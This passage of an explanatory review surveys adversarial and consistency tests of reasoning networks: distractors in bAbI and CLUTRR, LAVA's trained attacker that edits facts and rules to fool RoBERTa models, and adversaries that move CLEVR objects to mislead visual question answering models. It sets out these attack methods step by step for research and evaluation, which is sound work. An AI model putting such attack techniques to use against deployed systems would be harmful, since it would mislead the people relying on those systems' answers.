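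The wrong answers are violations under either explanation, but the fault may lie in the choice of training stories rather than in the external memory. To tell which, a researcher could train two identical DNCs, one on ordinary stories and the other on an equal number of mixed stories, then test both on new insertions. The mixed training set should leave out some pairs of tasks, so that the test includes combinations that neither network has met. If the second network answered correctly, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. If it still failed, the memory would be a more likely cause. A third network, trained on stories lengthened with irrelevant sentences from their own task, would show how much length alone matters.

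### Later tests of networks with memory

None of the later studies below ran this control on a DNC, but several tested parts of it on other networks. Das and colleagues replaced the six room names in bAbI with new ones, such as "library" for "office", without making the stories longer. On task 1, the accuracy of the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) fell from 97.7% to 44.7%, and Mamba's fell from 100% to 74.4%. Unfamiliar words can therefore cause many errors in a network with memory, even without added text.

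Training an RMT on padded stories seems to help it handle similar padding. Das and colleagues trained an RMT on unpadded task 2 stories and tested it on the easier task 1. It answered every question correctly without padding, but only 19% when book text lengthened the stories to about 1,000 tokens. In *BABILong*, RMTs trained on bAbI facts mixed with up to 16,000 tokens of book text lost little accuracy even at 128,000 tokens. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) examined the memory of such a network as it read a story with two facts. The memory changed visibly when the network read a fact and hardly changed during the book text.

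This comparison supports the explanation that unfamiliar input caused the failure, but the networks differed in more than their training stories. Das and colleagues' RMT had 770 million parameters and processed segments of 64 or 128 tokens, while the one in *BABILong* had 137 million and processed segments of 512. *Voltic* (2026) also points out that the benchmark's sets of different lengths don't contain exactly the same questions, though this is unlikely to explain a drop from 100% to 19%.

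Das and colleagues also removed the memory from their own network, MemReasoner. Without it, accuracy on task 1 was 100% on ordinary stories but 0% at 1,000 tokens, where the full network scored 91%. A suitable memory may therefore protect against distractors. However, the version without memory trained for only 5 rounds instead of 200, and it had to fit the whole story into a language model that accepts at most 1,024 tokens.

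The closest match to the missing control is an experiment in *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), which asked networks to work out how two people were related from short stories about families. Some networks trained on clean stories and others on stories with added facts. One network, MAC, keeps intermediate results in a memory as it reasons. After training on clean stories, it scored 63% on clean stories and 59% on stories that also contained facts about unconnected people. After training on stories with such facts, it scored 40% on stories of the same kind, with a standard error of about 10 points. Training with the added facts did not help MAC, but a network that received the stories' facts as a graph instead of text improved from 80% to 96%.

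The result is a reason not to assume that mixed training would have prevented the DNC's failure. But MAC works differently from the DNC, and its distractors came from the same kind of story as the question. The data may also have been faulty, since *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports that a later release of CLUTRR partly corrected a problem in the original version.

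## Do networks trained on facts and rules follow the logic when the facts change?

The attacks on the DNC tested the requirement that irrelevant sentences must not change the answer. A network that draws conclusions from stated facts must also change its answer when a fact the answer depends on is removed. For simple facts and rules, a solver can compute the correct new answer.

### Facts and rules in English

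In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained a transformer to judge whether a statement follows from a short list of facts and rules in English. They called the trained networks RuleTakers, a name later researchers also use for the data. In one example, the facts include "Bob is big" and "Bob is round", and the rules include "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The query "Bob is green" is true because Bob is big, therefore rough, and therefore green. "Bob is kind" is false because the only rule about kindness requires somebody to be young and round, and nothing shows that Bob is young.

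Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false. This also applies to negated conditions in rules. Given "Anyone who is not happy is smart", Sarah is smart unless the facts and rules imply that she is happy.

A program produced the data, so nobody had to label them. For each example, it generated 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, derived everything that follows from them, and picked equal numbers of true and false queries. Templates turned the facts, rules and queries into English. Each query has a depth, the number of reasoning steps it needs. A true query at depth 0 repeats a stated fact, while the query "Bob is green" has a depth of 2.

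Clark and colleagues trained separate networks on data with different maximum depths and tested them all on queries up to depth 5. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Greatest depth in training | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
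| 3 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The network trained only on depth 0 did much worse on deep queries than guessing, which would score about 50%. It had probably learned to treat every unstated fact as false. This shortcut works at depth 0, but it gives the wrong answer to a conclusion that takes several steps to derive, and to the negation of that conclusion. The network trained on depths up to 3 scored 97.6% on queries that needed five steps.

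The networks also scored above 90% on five of six versions of problems that other people had written by hand. But a network trained only on the templates scored just 66% on examples that crowd workers had rewritten in more natural English. Training on the rewritten examples raised accuracy to 98%. Clark and colleagues left open whether their networks were reasoning or only reproducing the answers of a system that does.

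### When a synonym changes the correct answer

Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, tested whether the high scores depended on shortcuts. They could not simply swap in synonyms, because even a synonym can change the correct answer. For example, the fact "Mark is smart" and the rules "If Mark is smart then John is tall" and "Tall people are nice" together imply that John is nice. If an attacker changes only the fact, to "Mark is intelligent", the first rule no longer applies because nothing states that Mark is smart, and "John is nice" becomes false.

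Gaskell and colleagues measured how much recomputing the labels matters, using synonym-replacement versions of two existing attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler. They attacked a RuleTakers network built on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. Judged by the original labels, HotFlip succeeded in 81% of cases and TextFooler in 84%. When a solver recomputed the labels, the rates fell to 22% and 10%. In most of the apparent successes, therefore, the network had changed its answer, but the correct answer had changed too.

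This verdict depends on treating "smart" and "intelligent" as unrelated symbols, as the solver does. An ordinary reader would say that an intelligent Mark is smart and that John is still nice, which would make the network's changed answer wrong. The solver's logic is a fairer standard for this network because it determined all the training labels, but a test of a general language model would have to state whether synonyms count as equivalent.

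### How LAVA builds an attack

Gaskell and colleagues' own method, LAVA, trains one network to attack another. The target network is called the victim. Each attack has five steps.

1. The attacker, also a transformer, reads the query, facts and rules. It produces one probability for negating the query, one for deleting each sentence, and one for replacing each fact with a rule.
2. LAVA draws a set of edits from these probabilities, with at most three deletions and three replacements. It makes the same edits to the English text and to the logic program that the text came from.
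3. A solver called ProbLog computes the correct answer to the edited query. In fewer than 2% of cases it can't, because the edited rules depend on one another in a circle that includes a "not". LAVA counts these attacks as failures.
4. The victim reads the edited text and gives a probability for each answer.
5. The attacker receives a higher reward the more probability the victim gives to the wrong answer, and training makes the edits that earned high rewards more likely.

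If X is the original example and X′ the edited one, the attacker maximises

Σ p_A(X′ | X) log p_V(ŷ | X′)

where the sum runs over possible edits, p_A is the attacker's probability of choosing X′, p_V is the victim's probability for an answer, and ŷ is the opposite of the solver's answer to X′. LAVA needs only the victim's probabilities, so it can attack a network without access to its internal weights.

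Negating the query reverses the correct answer. Replacing a fact with a rule preserves it, because the rule's conditions are other stated facts. For instance, "If Charlie is furry then Dave is big" can replace "Dave is big" if the text also states that Charlie is furry. Deleting a sentence may or may not change the answer, so LAVA needs the solver. The metamorphic relation is that the victim's answer must match the solver's after each edit, so a network that always repeated its old answer would fail whenever an edit changed the correct one.

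One successful attack began with seven facts, six rules and the query "Dave is not big". One of the facts was "Dave is big", so the victim model correctly answered that the query was false. The attacker changed the query to "Dave is big" and deleted three facts, including "Fiona is round" and "Charlie is furry". It also replaced the fact "Dave is big" with the rule "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big", and turned two other facts into rules. The only fact left was that Fiona is blue, and nothing more follows from it, so "Dave is big" was now false. The victim answered that it was true.

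### How often the attacks succeeded

LAVA succeeded in 28.6% of attacks on RoBERTa-large, 30.1% on the smaller RoBERTa-base, and 52.5% on DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version. These figures are the models' error rates on the edited examples, so they include queries the models would have got wrong anyway. This makes little difference for RoBERTa-large, which got only 0.7% of the original examples wrong, but DistilRoBERTa got 24.3% wrong, so the attack roughly doubled its error rate.

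Gaskell and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the edits, all against RoBERTa-large.

| How the attack chose its edits | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 10.4 |
| At random, but favouring sentences that share words with the query | 12.1 |
| Trained attacker | 28.6 |
| Trained attacker that could not negate the query | 25.1 |
| Trained attacker that could not replace facts with rules | 10.9 |
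| Trained attacker that could not delete sentences | 10.0 |

Random edits overlapped with the original sentences about as much as the trained attacker's edits did, so the amount of editing does not explain the difference between 10.4% and 28.6%. Replacement and deletion seem to work together. Replacement makes a fact depend on other facts, and deletion can then remove one of them, as in the case of Dave.

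When the attacker drew 16 sets of edits for each example and kept the most damaging, its success rate rose to just under half. If each draw had an independent 28.6% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on more than 99% of examples. The model's failures are therefore concentrated in certain examples, mostly those with long proofs. The attacker's success rate was 19.3% when a proof used one sentence, 30.0% when it used two, and 47.4% when it used three or more. It was zero for the one-fifth of examples in which no fact or rule was relevant to the query, because the attacker had no edit that could link the query to the text.

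Some of the errors may come from unfamiliar text rather than poor logic. Gaskell and colleagues limited the number of edits because an attacker that could rewrite most of the sentences easily caused errors in the victim model, and they could not tell whether unfamiliar text or poor logic was responsible. Even with the limit, LAVA adds rules about particular people, such as Fiona and Charlie. The training data generator usually wrote rules about "someone" and started a rule with a named individual only 20% of the time.

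### The weaknesses and the effect of retraining

Most of LAVA's successful attacks also worked on other models. Of those that fooled RoBERTa-large, 84.4% also fooled RoBERTa-base and 82.1% fooled DistilRoBERTa. For TextFooler and HotFlip, the transfer rates from RoBERTa-large to RoBERTa-base were 64.6% and 55.1%. LAVA therefore found weaknesses that the models shared, though all three are from the same model family and learned from the same data.

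Gaskell and colleagues read through the successful attacks and describe several patterns, but don't count how often each occurs. The victim often accepted a query whose words appeared among the conditions of a rule. In the example about Dave, the attacker had also created the rule "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big", which includes "Dave is big" as a condition but doesn't assert it. In examples with long proofs, the victim often kept its old answer after the attacker deleted a fact at the start of the chain. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the network searches backwards from the query and stops too soon.

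The victim model also had trouble distinguishing rules that differ only in who they apply to, such as "If someone is happy then they like John" and "If someone is happy then Anne likes John". The attacker could not create general rules of this kind, so its success rate doesn't show how far a more flexible attack could exploit them.

To see whether training would remove the weaknesses, Gaskell and colleagues added the edited examples to the original data and continued training the models they had attacked. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

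| Victim | Original examples, before | Original examples, after | Edited examples, before | Edited examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.3 | 99.7 | 71.4 | 96.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 97.9 | 98.6 | 69.9 | 94.9 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 75.7 | 89.1 | 47.5 | 85.4 |

The retrained networks handled these edits far better and did no worse on the original examples. But the edits came from attackers trained to fool the old versions. Gaskell and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the retrained networks, and their description doesn't make clear whether they tested the networks on edited examples left out of training. The result shows that the networks could learn to answer this kind of example, but a new attacker might still find other failures.

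### Deleted rules and contradictions in later models

In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) tested newer models on problems with facts, rules and several yes-or-no queries. They counted a problem as solved only if every answer was right. BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama solved all the original problems, and still solved all of them after the researchers removed a redundant rule. After the researchers removed a rule needed for the main chain of reasoning, the models solved only 25% to 29.5% of the problems.

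The models' score fell to zero when Bao and colleagues added a fact that contradicted the others. This result is harder to interpret because some of the measured failures are disagreements about how to handle a contradiction. By convention, the researchers label every query about a contradictory set of facts false. GPT-4o followed this convention on 56% of individual queries. Given that A implies B, that A is true and that B is false, it often identified the conflict and still concluded B. This breaks the convention, but B follows from the first two statements. Bao and colleagues also translated some problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of 42 queries about contradictory facts, 12 had valid proofs, although the benchmark labels all 42 false.

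Bao and colleagues also found that a model can learn to keep its answer even when the answer should change. When they trained a version of Qwen2 to give the same output for equivalent wordings of a rule, its accuracy on reworded rules rose from 63.5% to 99.3%, but its accuracy after essential information was deleted fell from 100% to 59%. Further training that rewarded agreement with a solver restored accuracy after these deletions to 100% but lowered accuracy on reworded rules to 77.3%.

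### Family stories with extra facts

RuleTakers provides the rules, but a network must learn them in CLUTRR, a set of family stories by Sinha and colleagues. A program creates a random family as a graph, in which people are points and relationships are links. It chooses two people and a chain of links between them, and crowd workers turn the links into short narratives. Sinha and colleagues collected 6,016 of these narratives and joined them to make longer stories.

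In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. Frank then phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The question is how Brett and Jim are related. Because Frank and Boyd are brothers, Brett is also Boyd's father, which makes him Jim's grandfather.

Sinha and colleagues defined three kinds of extra facts by where they join the chain. The examples here extend the story about Frank.

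| Extra facts | Where they join the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | At two people on the chain, giving a second route between them | Carol is the mother of Frank and Boyd |
| Irrelevant | At one of the two people in the question, leading away from the chain | Brett has a sister, Ann |
| Disconnected | Nowhere | Dora is Ed's aunt |

None of these facts changes the answer. Six of the networks Sinha and colleagues tested read the stories as text: two BiLSTMs, which read the words in both directions; a Relation Network (RN), which compares parts of the story in pairs; MAC; the language model BERT; and BERT with an additional LSTM. A seventh, a graph attention network (GAT), received the links themselves and learned how much weight to give each one. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

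| Trained on | Tested on | BiLSTM with attention | BiLSTM with averaging | RN | MAC | BERT | BERT-LSTM | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 58 | 53 | 49 | 63 | 37 | 67 | 100 |
| Clean | Supporting | 76 | 64 | 58 | 71 | 28 | 66 | 24 |
| Clean | Irrelevant | 70 | 76 | 59 | 69 | 24 | 55 | 51 |
| Clean | Disconnected | 49 | 45 | 50 | 59 | 24 | 50 | 80 |
| Supporting | Supporting | 67 | 66 | 68 | 65 | 32 | 57 | 98 |
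| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 51 | 52 | 50 | 56 | 25 | 53 | 93 |
| Disconnected | Disconnected | 57 | 57 | 45 | 40 | 17 | 47 | 96 |

Four of the text networks did better when the stories contained supporting or irrelevant facts. The BiLSTM with averaging improved from 53% to 76% with irrelevant facts. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences provide clues, such as a person's gender. This is plausible because they had replaced the names with placeholders, so a network could not infer from "Brett" that the answer was "grandfather" rather than "grandmother". An otherwise irrelevant sentence that calls the same person "he" would help.

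The GAT scored 100% on clean stories but 24% when supporting facts were added. A clean story is a single chain, and a supporting fact turns part of it into a loop, a shape the network had never seen in training. Irrelevant facts, which add a branch to the chain, lowered accuracy to 51%. Sinha and colleagues write that disconnected facts, which leave the chain unchanged, caused no drop in performance. However, their table shows 80% accuracy with a standard error of 17 percentage points, so it is unclear whether disconnected facts lowered accuracy.

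After training on stories with the same kind of extra facts, the GAT scored between 93% and 98%. Its failures therefore came from the narrow range of graphs in its training data, not from an inability to handle loops or branches. By contrast, five of the six text networks did worse on stories with irrelevant facts when they had trained on such stories than when they had trained on clean ones.

### Reading the story and following the chain

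The GAT had a large advantage because it did not have to extract relationships from text. Sinha and colleagues tested how much this mattered by using the same crowd-written passages in training and testing, so that the wording was familiar but the logical patterns were still new. The text networks then performed about as well as the GAT, so most of the gap came from the difficulty of extracting relationships from unfamiliar sentences.

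*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a newer system. Its reasoning module solved every CLUTRR story with 5 to 10 relationships when it received the graph of relationships. When a language model with 7 billion parameters extracted the graph from the text instead, the module solved only 34.6% of the test stories. The language model extracted 88.6% of the stated relationships correctly, but it also invented relationships for 31% of the pairs that the story did not connect. Training the extraction step raised accuracy to 64.6%.

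Separating reading from reasoning can also help language models that read well but reason poorly. On bAbI's path-finding task, which Chan and colleagues used in their attack on the DNC, GPT-3 answered 21% of questions correctly when given a few examples. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* used GPT-3 only to translate the sentences into formal facts, left finding the route to a solver, and reached 100% accuracy.

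Extra facts can still mislead a system that uses a solver. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, added random errors to correct CLUTRR graphs, such as a wrong link between two people who had nothing to do with the question. A solver given the whole graph became much less accurate as the errors accumulated, because a contradiction anywhere in the graph could affect its answer. Accuracy held up when a solver received only the links connecting the two people in the question.

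Language models benefited from the same selection. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o extract a graph and then gave it only the relevant chain, it answered 61.9% of CLUTRR questions correctly, compared with 50.7% without the selection step.

### Recent language models and family stories

*CLUTRR* scores alone don't show whether distractors are the problem. *PBEBench* (2025) reports poor results for openly available models and names distractors as a likely cause, along with the lack of training and the lack of an explicit graph. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time. They wrote each fact as a separate sentence, reduced the stories to the facts needed for the answer, and then altered these short versions to test seven open models that answered without a reasoning phase.

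The models lost between 19% and 56% of their accuracy when two distractors were attached to the chain. In this test they could reply that the facts were insufficient, so some of the loss may be refusals rather than wrong answers. When the models had to choose an answer, shuffling the facts lowered accuracy by 5 to 25 percentage points, although their order doesn't affect who is related to whom. With a single contradictory fact, the models lost 32% to 42% of their accuracy.

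Jwa and colleagues also deleted a fact needed for the answer, much as LAVA does, so the correct response became that the facts were insufficient. On a set of questions with undisputed answers, the three largest models generally gave this response, but Llama-3.1-8B still answered 68% of the questions and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B answered 64%.

Models that reason before answering did much better. GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were about as accurate on whole stories as on the shortened ones. Their remaining errors were mostly on questions with debatable labels. About 47% of the CLUTRR questions involve a link such as "child of an uncle" or "spouse of a child", where a step-relation or an in-law makes another answer possible. The three models scored between 99% and 100% on 133 questions without such links, and between 84% and 86% on 131 questions with them.

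GPT-5's results also depended on whether the prompt stated the benchmark's conventions. When GPT-5 could reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, it gave the expected answer to 44.7% of questions. After Jwa and colleagues added CLUTRR's rules to the prompt, it gave the expected answer to 89%. Many of its apparent errors had come from applying real-world kinship, in which a brother may be a half-brother and a child may be a stepchild.

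Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, changed the vocabulary of problems without adding extra facts. In one pair, the first version stated that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is Eric's parent, then asked how Julia is related to Eric. The second version defined "wug" as sibling and "nuk" as parent, and stated the same facts with these words. In both versions, Julia is Eric's aunt. Pashby tested 500 such pairs on four models that had to answer without showing their reasoning. Consistent accuracy can be calculated from the published counts.

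| Model | Right with ordinary words (%) | Right with invented words (%) | Consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 92.0 |

The figures for Qwen3.8-27B probably overstate its trouble with the logic. About half its answers to the invented-word problems were not on the list of accepted terms. Pashby counted "grandchild" as wrong, for example, because the expected answer specified a gender. The other three models almost always used accepted terms, so this cannot explain their gaps. The invented-word prompts were also longer and could list the facts in a different order, so the vocabulary may not be the only cause.

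When Pashby allowed up to 512 tokens of reasoning, the difference between the two versions shrank to less than 1.5 percentage points in all four models. In a separate set of problems with unrelated families added as distractors, Gemma 4 31B answered 92% correctly with ordinary words and 56.4% with invented ones, again without a reasoning phase. Listing the 15 possible answers in the prompt raised these figures to 95.6% and 91.6%.

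## Can visual reasoning models be misled by moving objects in a scene?

LAVA can check its edits because every RuleTakers text comes with a logic program. Similarly, some computer-drawn pictures come with a record of every object and its position. Researchers can use the record to rearrange the objects and compute whether the correct answer to a question has changed.

A visual question answering model receives a picture and a question about it, and returns an answer. An image classifier has one fixed task, such as naming the main object, and attackers who alter its pixels keep the changes tiny to preserve the label. A question usually concerns only part of the picture, so a tester can change much more. *Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) gives the example of a box between two spheres. The answer to "Is a box between the spheres?" stays "yes" wherever the box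 moves, as long as it doesn't pass either sphere. Whether a move is semantics-preserving therefore depends on the question.

### How CLEVR computes its answers

Johnson and colleagues introduced CLEVR in 2017 to test visual reasoning. It has about 700,000 training examples and 150,000 validation examples, each with a picture, a question and an answer. Each picture shows up to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, which are large or small, metal or rubber, and vary in colour. Graphics software draws the picture from a scene graph that records these attributes and each object's position.

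Each question also has a program that computes the answer from the scene graph. Take the question "What size is the cube to the left of the brown object behind the red ball?" The program finds the red ball, finds the objects behind it, keeps the brown one, finds the objects to its left, keeps the cube and reads its size. Here is a small invented scene for this question, with positions between −3 and 3:

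| Object | Left (−) to right (+) | Front (−) to back (+) |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 0 | −1 |
| Brown cylinder | 1 | 2 |
| Small cube | −2 | 1 |
| Large cube | 2 | 0 |

The brown cylinder is behind the ball, and the only cube to its left is the small one, so the answer is "small".

### An adversary that moves objects

Mouselinos and colleagues trained a neural network, the adversary, to rearrange scenes so that another model would answer questions about them wrongly. The adversary receives the question and the scene graph, then chooses one of seven left–right shifts and one of seven front–back shifts for each object. This gives 49 options per object and up to 49¹⁰ combinations for a scene with ten objects. The adversary cannot add, remove or recolour objects.

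Every new scene must pass two checks. The first reruns the question's program and rejects the scene if the answer has changed, much as LAVA's solver recomputes labels. The second applies CLEVR's scene rules, which require objects to stay within the original bounds, not be too close together, and each have at least 200 visible pixels. Without this second check, the adversary learned to spread the objects so far apart that the view zoomed out and large objects looked small.

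In the invented scene, the adversary could move the small cube to (−1, −2). It would still be left of the cylinder, so the program would still return "small" and the scene would pass. If the adversary instead swapped the two cubes' left–right positions, the program would return "large" and the first check would reject the scene.

The model under attack then answers the question for the new picture, and the adversary receives a reward:

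| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| A right answer becomes wrong | 1 |
| An answer that was already wrong changes | 0.1 |
| The answer stays the same | −0.1 |
| The scene fails a check | −0.8 |

If the model answered "small" before the small cube moved and "large" afterwards, the adversary would receive a reward of 1. Part of the adversary, called the critic, predicts the reward. Training minimises −(r − v) log p, where r is the actual reward, v is the prediction and p is the probability the adversary assigned to its chosen moves. This makes moves more likely if their reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. The method needs only the attacked model's answers, whereas LAVA also needs its probabilities.

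### How far accuracy fell

Mouselinos and colleagues attacked seven models. They trained a separate adversary for each set of 10, 100 or 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 30 runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | How it works | Clean | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | Focuses on parts of the picture in turn | 72.1 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 70.2 |
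| RN | Compares parts of the picture in pairs | 93.2 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| FiLM | Uses the question to adjust how it processes the picture | 96.2 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 |
| IEP | Turns the question into a program of small networks | 96.9 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 |
| TbD | Also builds a program, with an attention map at each step | 99.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| MDETR | A transformer that locates objects relevant to the question | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
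| State-Input Transformer | Reads the scene graph instead of a picture | 96.8 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

With sets of 10, SAN, RN, FiLM and IEP lost 10 to 13 percentage points, while TbD and MDETR lost 5 to 6. IEP and TbD both build a program, but IEP lost more than twice as much, so building a program does not in itself explain the difference. Questions that ask how many objects there are, or whether one exists, were the easiest to exploit. Mouselinos and colleagues suggest that these questions often need several steps of reasoning, any of which can fail.

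With sets of 1,000, no model lost more than 3 points. The attack was weaker on these sets because one adversary had to learn useful moves for all 1,000 examples, so the small drop doesn't show that the scenes were safer. The results for sets of 10 are a closer estimate of how many scenes have a misleading arrangement, though they may also miss some.

Accuracy also varied widely between sets. In the worst set of 10, FiLM's reported accuracy was 48%, although ten answers can only give multiples of 10%. The figure matches the clean accuracy of 96.2% multiplied by 0.5, so the adversary probably spoiled half of the answers. By the same calculation, it spoiled four in ten for MDETR, three in ten for TbD and two in ten for the State-Input Transformer.

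Misleading arrangements are rare. Mouselinos and colleagues took a set of 10 examples on which the adversary had succeeded and tried up to 5,000 random valid rearrangements of each. FiLM's accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and the accuracy of TbD and MDETR did not fall at all. Testing with random moves alone would have made these models look almost perfectly robust. The adversary was also less effective without the scene graph. When it worked from the picture instead, it lowered FiLM's accuracy only to 93.6% with sets of 10, and had no effect on TbD or MDETR.

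The rearranged scenes seem to be fair tests. In a small test, people compared the original and rearranged pictures and judged whether the answer to the question had changed. For 91% of the cases that had fooled a model, they correctly said the answer was the same. People answer about 92.6% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly, so the remaining 9% may be ordinary mistakes. A separate object detector also found the same objects, with the same attributes, before and after the moves.

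### Relations for photographs

A photograph has no scene graph from which to compute an answer. *Perception Matters* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced MetaVQA, which avoids this problem by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. MetaVQA uses an object detector and existing object outlines to write simple questions and edit the pictures.

Yuan and colleagues tested ten versions of six models on photographs from VQA 2.0, a standard data set. The table gives the violation rate in per cent for one version of each model.

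| Test | Requirement | GridFeat+MoVie | Oscar | MCAN | Pythia | VisualBERT | ViLBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | The number of people and giraffes equals the number of people plus the number of giraffes | 95.0 | 84.9 | 92.3 | 97.9 | 35.2 | 23.9 |
| Reversion | "Is there any giraffe?" and "Is there no giraffe?" get opposite answers | 68.8 | 34.9 | 47.9 | 73.2 | 82.4 | 98.7 |
| Reordering | "People and giraffes" and "giraffes and people" get the same count | 24.1 | 23.7 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 18.0 | 8.8 |
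| Cutting | After a cut between objects, the answers for the pieces combine to give the answer for the whole | 37.0 | 35.2 | 45.8 | 74.3 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Insertion | Pasting in an object that the question doesn't mention leaves the answer unchanged | 11.8 | 5.7 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Removal | Covering an object that the question doesn't mention leaves the answer unchanged | 10.8 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
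| Removal+ | Covering an object that the question does mention lowers the count by one | 88.1 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 97.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

GridFeat+MoVie won the 2020 VQA Challenge, a competition scored by ordinary accuracy, and part of it is designed for counting. It still violated the partition relation in 95% of tests. All the versions in the table except ViLBERT may have trained on the test photographs, so unfamiliar pictures are unlikely to be the main cause of the violations.

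VisualBERT and ViLBERT look far more reliable than the other models in most rows, but they answered "0" to most counting questions. Repeating that answer satisfies the partition relation, because 0 = 0 + 0, and every relation that requires the same count twice. It violates Removal+, which requires the two counts to differ by one. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) describes how a rule like this, which turns the old answer into the new one, can catch consistent errors without a label.

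Yuan and colleagues call all these violations failures of perception, but some of the relations also test other skills. Reversion requires a model to interpret "no" correctly, and partition requires it to interpret a question about the total of two kinds of object. Oscar violated partition in 85% of tests but insertion and removal in only 4% to 6%, which suggests that the form of the question matters. However, the rates are not directly comparable, because partition requires three numbers to be consistent, while a model can pass insertion and removal by repeating one wrong number.

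### Tests of multimodal language models

Researchers have since applied similar relations to multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text. One of the studies below used CLEVR pictures, but none trained an adversary to move objects. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 78% of 127 questions about objects' attributes. Blurring the pictures changed 26% of all its answers from right to wrong, adding random noise changed 33%, and solarisation, which inverts the brighter tones, changed 56%. Solarisation also changes colours, so the original answer to a colour question may no longer be right.

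Much smaller changes can also alter answers. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made pictures from physics questions slightly brighter or darker, trying up to 15 versions of each. They found a version that changed the answer for 9.6% of pictures with GPT-5.5, 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% with Gemma-3-12B. A single random version would change fewer answers, because these rates count every picture for which any version tried changed the answer. Some changes may have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

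Jung and colleagues traced how such a change can spread through a model's written reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for two nearly identical pictures until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. The two texts then led to different answers. In the open models, the probabilities of the two most likely options differed by less than 0.3 at 93% of the words or word pieces where the texts diverged, compared with only 12% of the others.

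Other relations require the answer to change. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), models received two photographs of a scene and had to say how the camera had moved between them. Swapping the photographs should reverse the answer. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, but reversed its answer in only 59.7% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In *Grounding on Request* (2026), researchers told models to answer from a picture and ignore a competing caption, then edited the picture to change the correct answer. In nine of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, at least a quarter of the initially correct answers did not change to match the edited picture.

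In *MetaRA*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied four relations to 31 combinations of model and task. They reworded each question and also adjusted the picture's brightness or angle, altered an object's details, replaced the background or style, or added text. They report overall failure rates between 5.8% and 14.4%. Some rates for individual data sets exceed 90% and are probably accuracies mislabelled as failure rates, which makes the individual rates harder to use.

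Some of the failures that Xu and colleagues count are also false reports. For questions about text in pictures, they mirrored the images instead of changing objects' details. One model read the mirrored title of a book called "Vermont Beautiful" as "TNOMREV LUFITUAEB". They count this as an error, but the model had copied the letters in the order they appeared. Models failed 11.3% of these tests on average, and an unknown share of those failures may be of this kind.

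### Perception or reasoning?

*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) defines two ways a wrong answer can arise. In a perceptual failure, the model doesn't extract the fact it needs from the picture. In a process failure, the model extracts the fact but gives an answer that doesn't follow from it.

The State-Input Transformer helps separate failures of vision from failures of reasoning because it receives every object's exact attributes and position. The adversary still lowered its accuracy from 96.8% to 89.3%, mostly by placing objects close together, so poor vision cannot explain all the failures on CLEVR. The result doesn't show how many failures come from vision in the other models. RN, FiLM and IEP lost more accuracy than the State-Input Transformer, but TbD and MDETR lost less, even though they work from pictures. A better comparison would attack two versions of the same model, one that receives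 pictures and one that receives scene graphs. Mouselinos and colleagues had trained an RN on scene graphs, but they used it as part of the adversary and attacked only the version that receives pictures.

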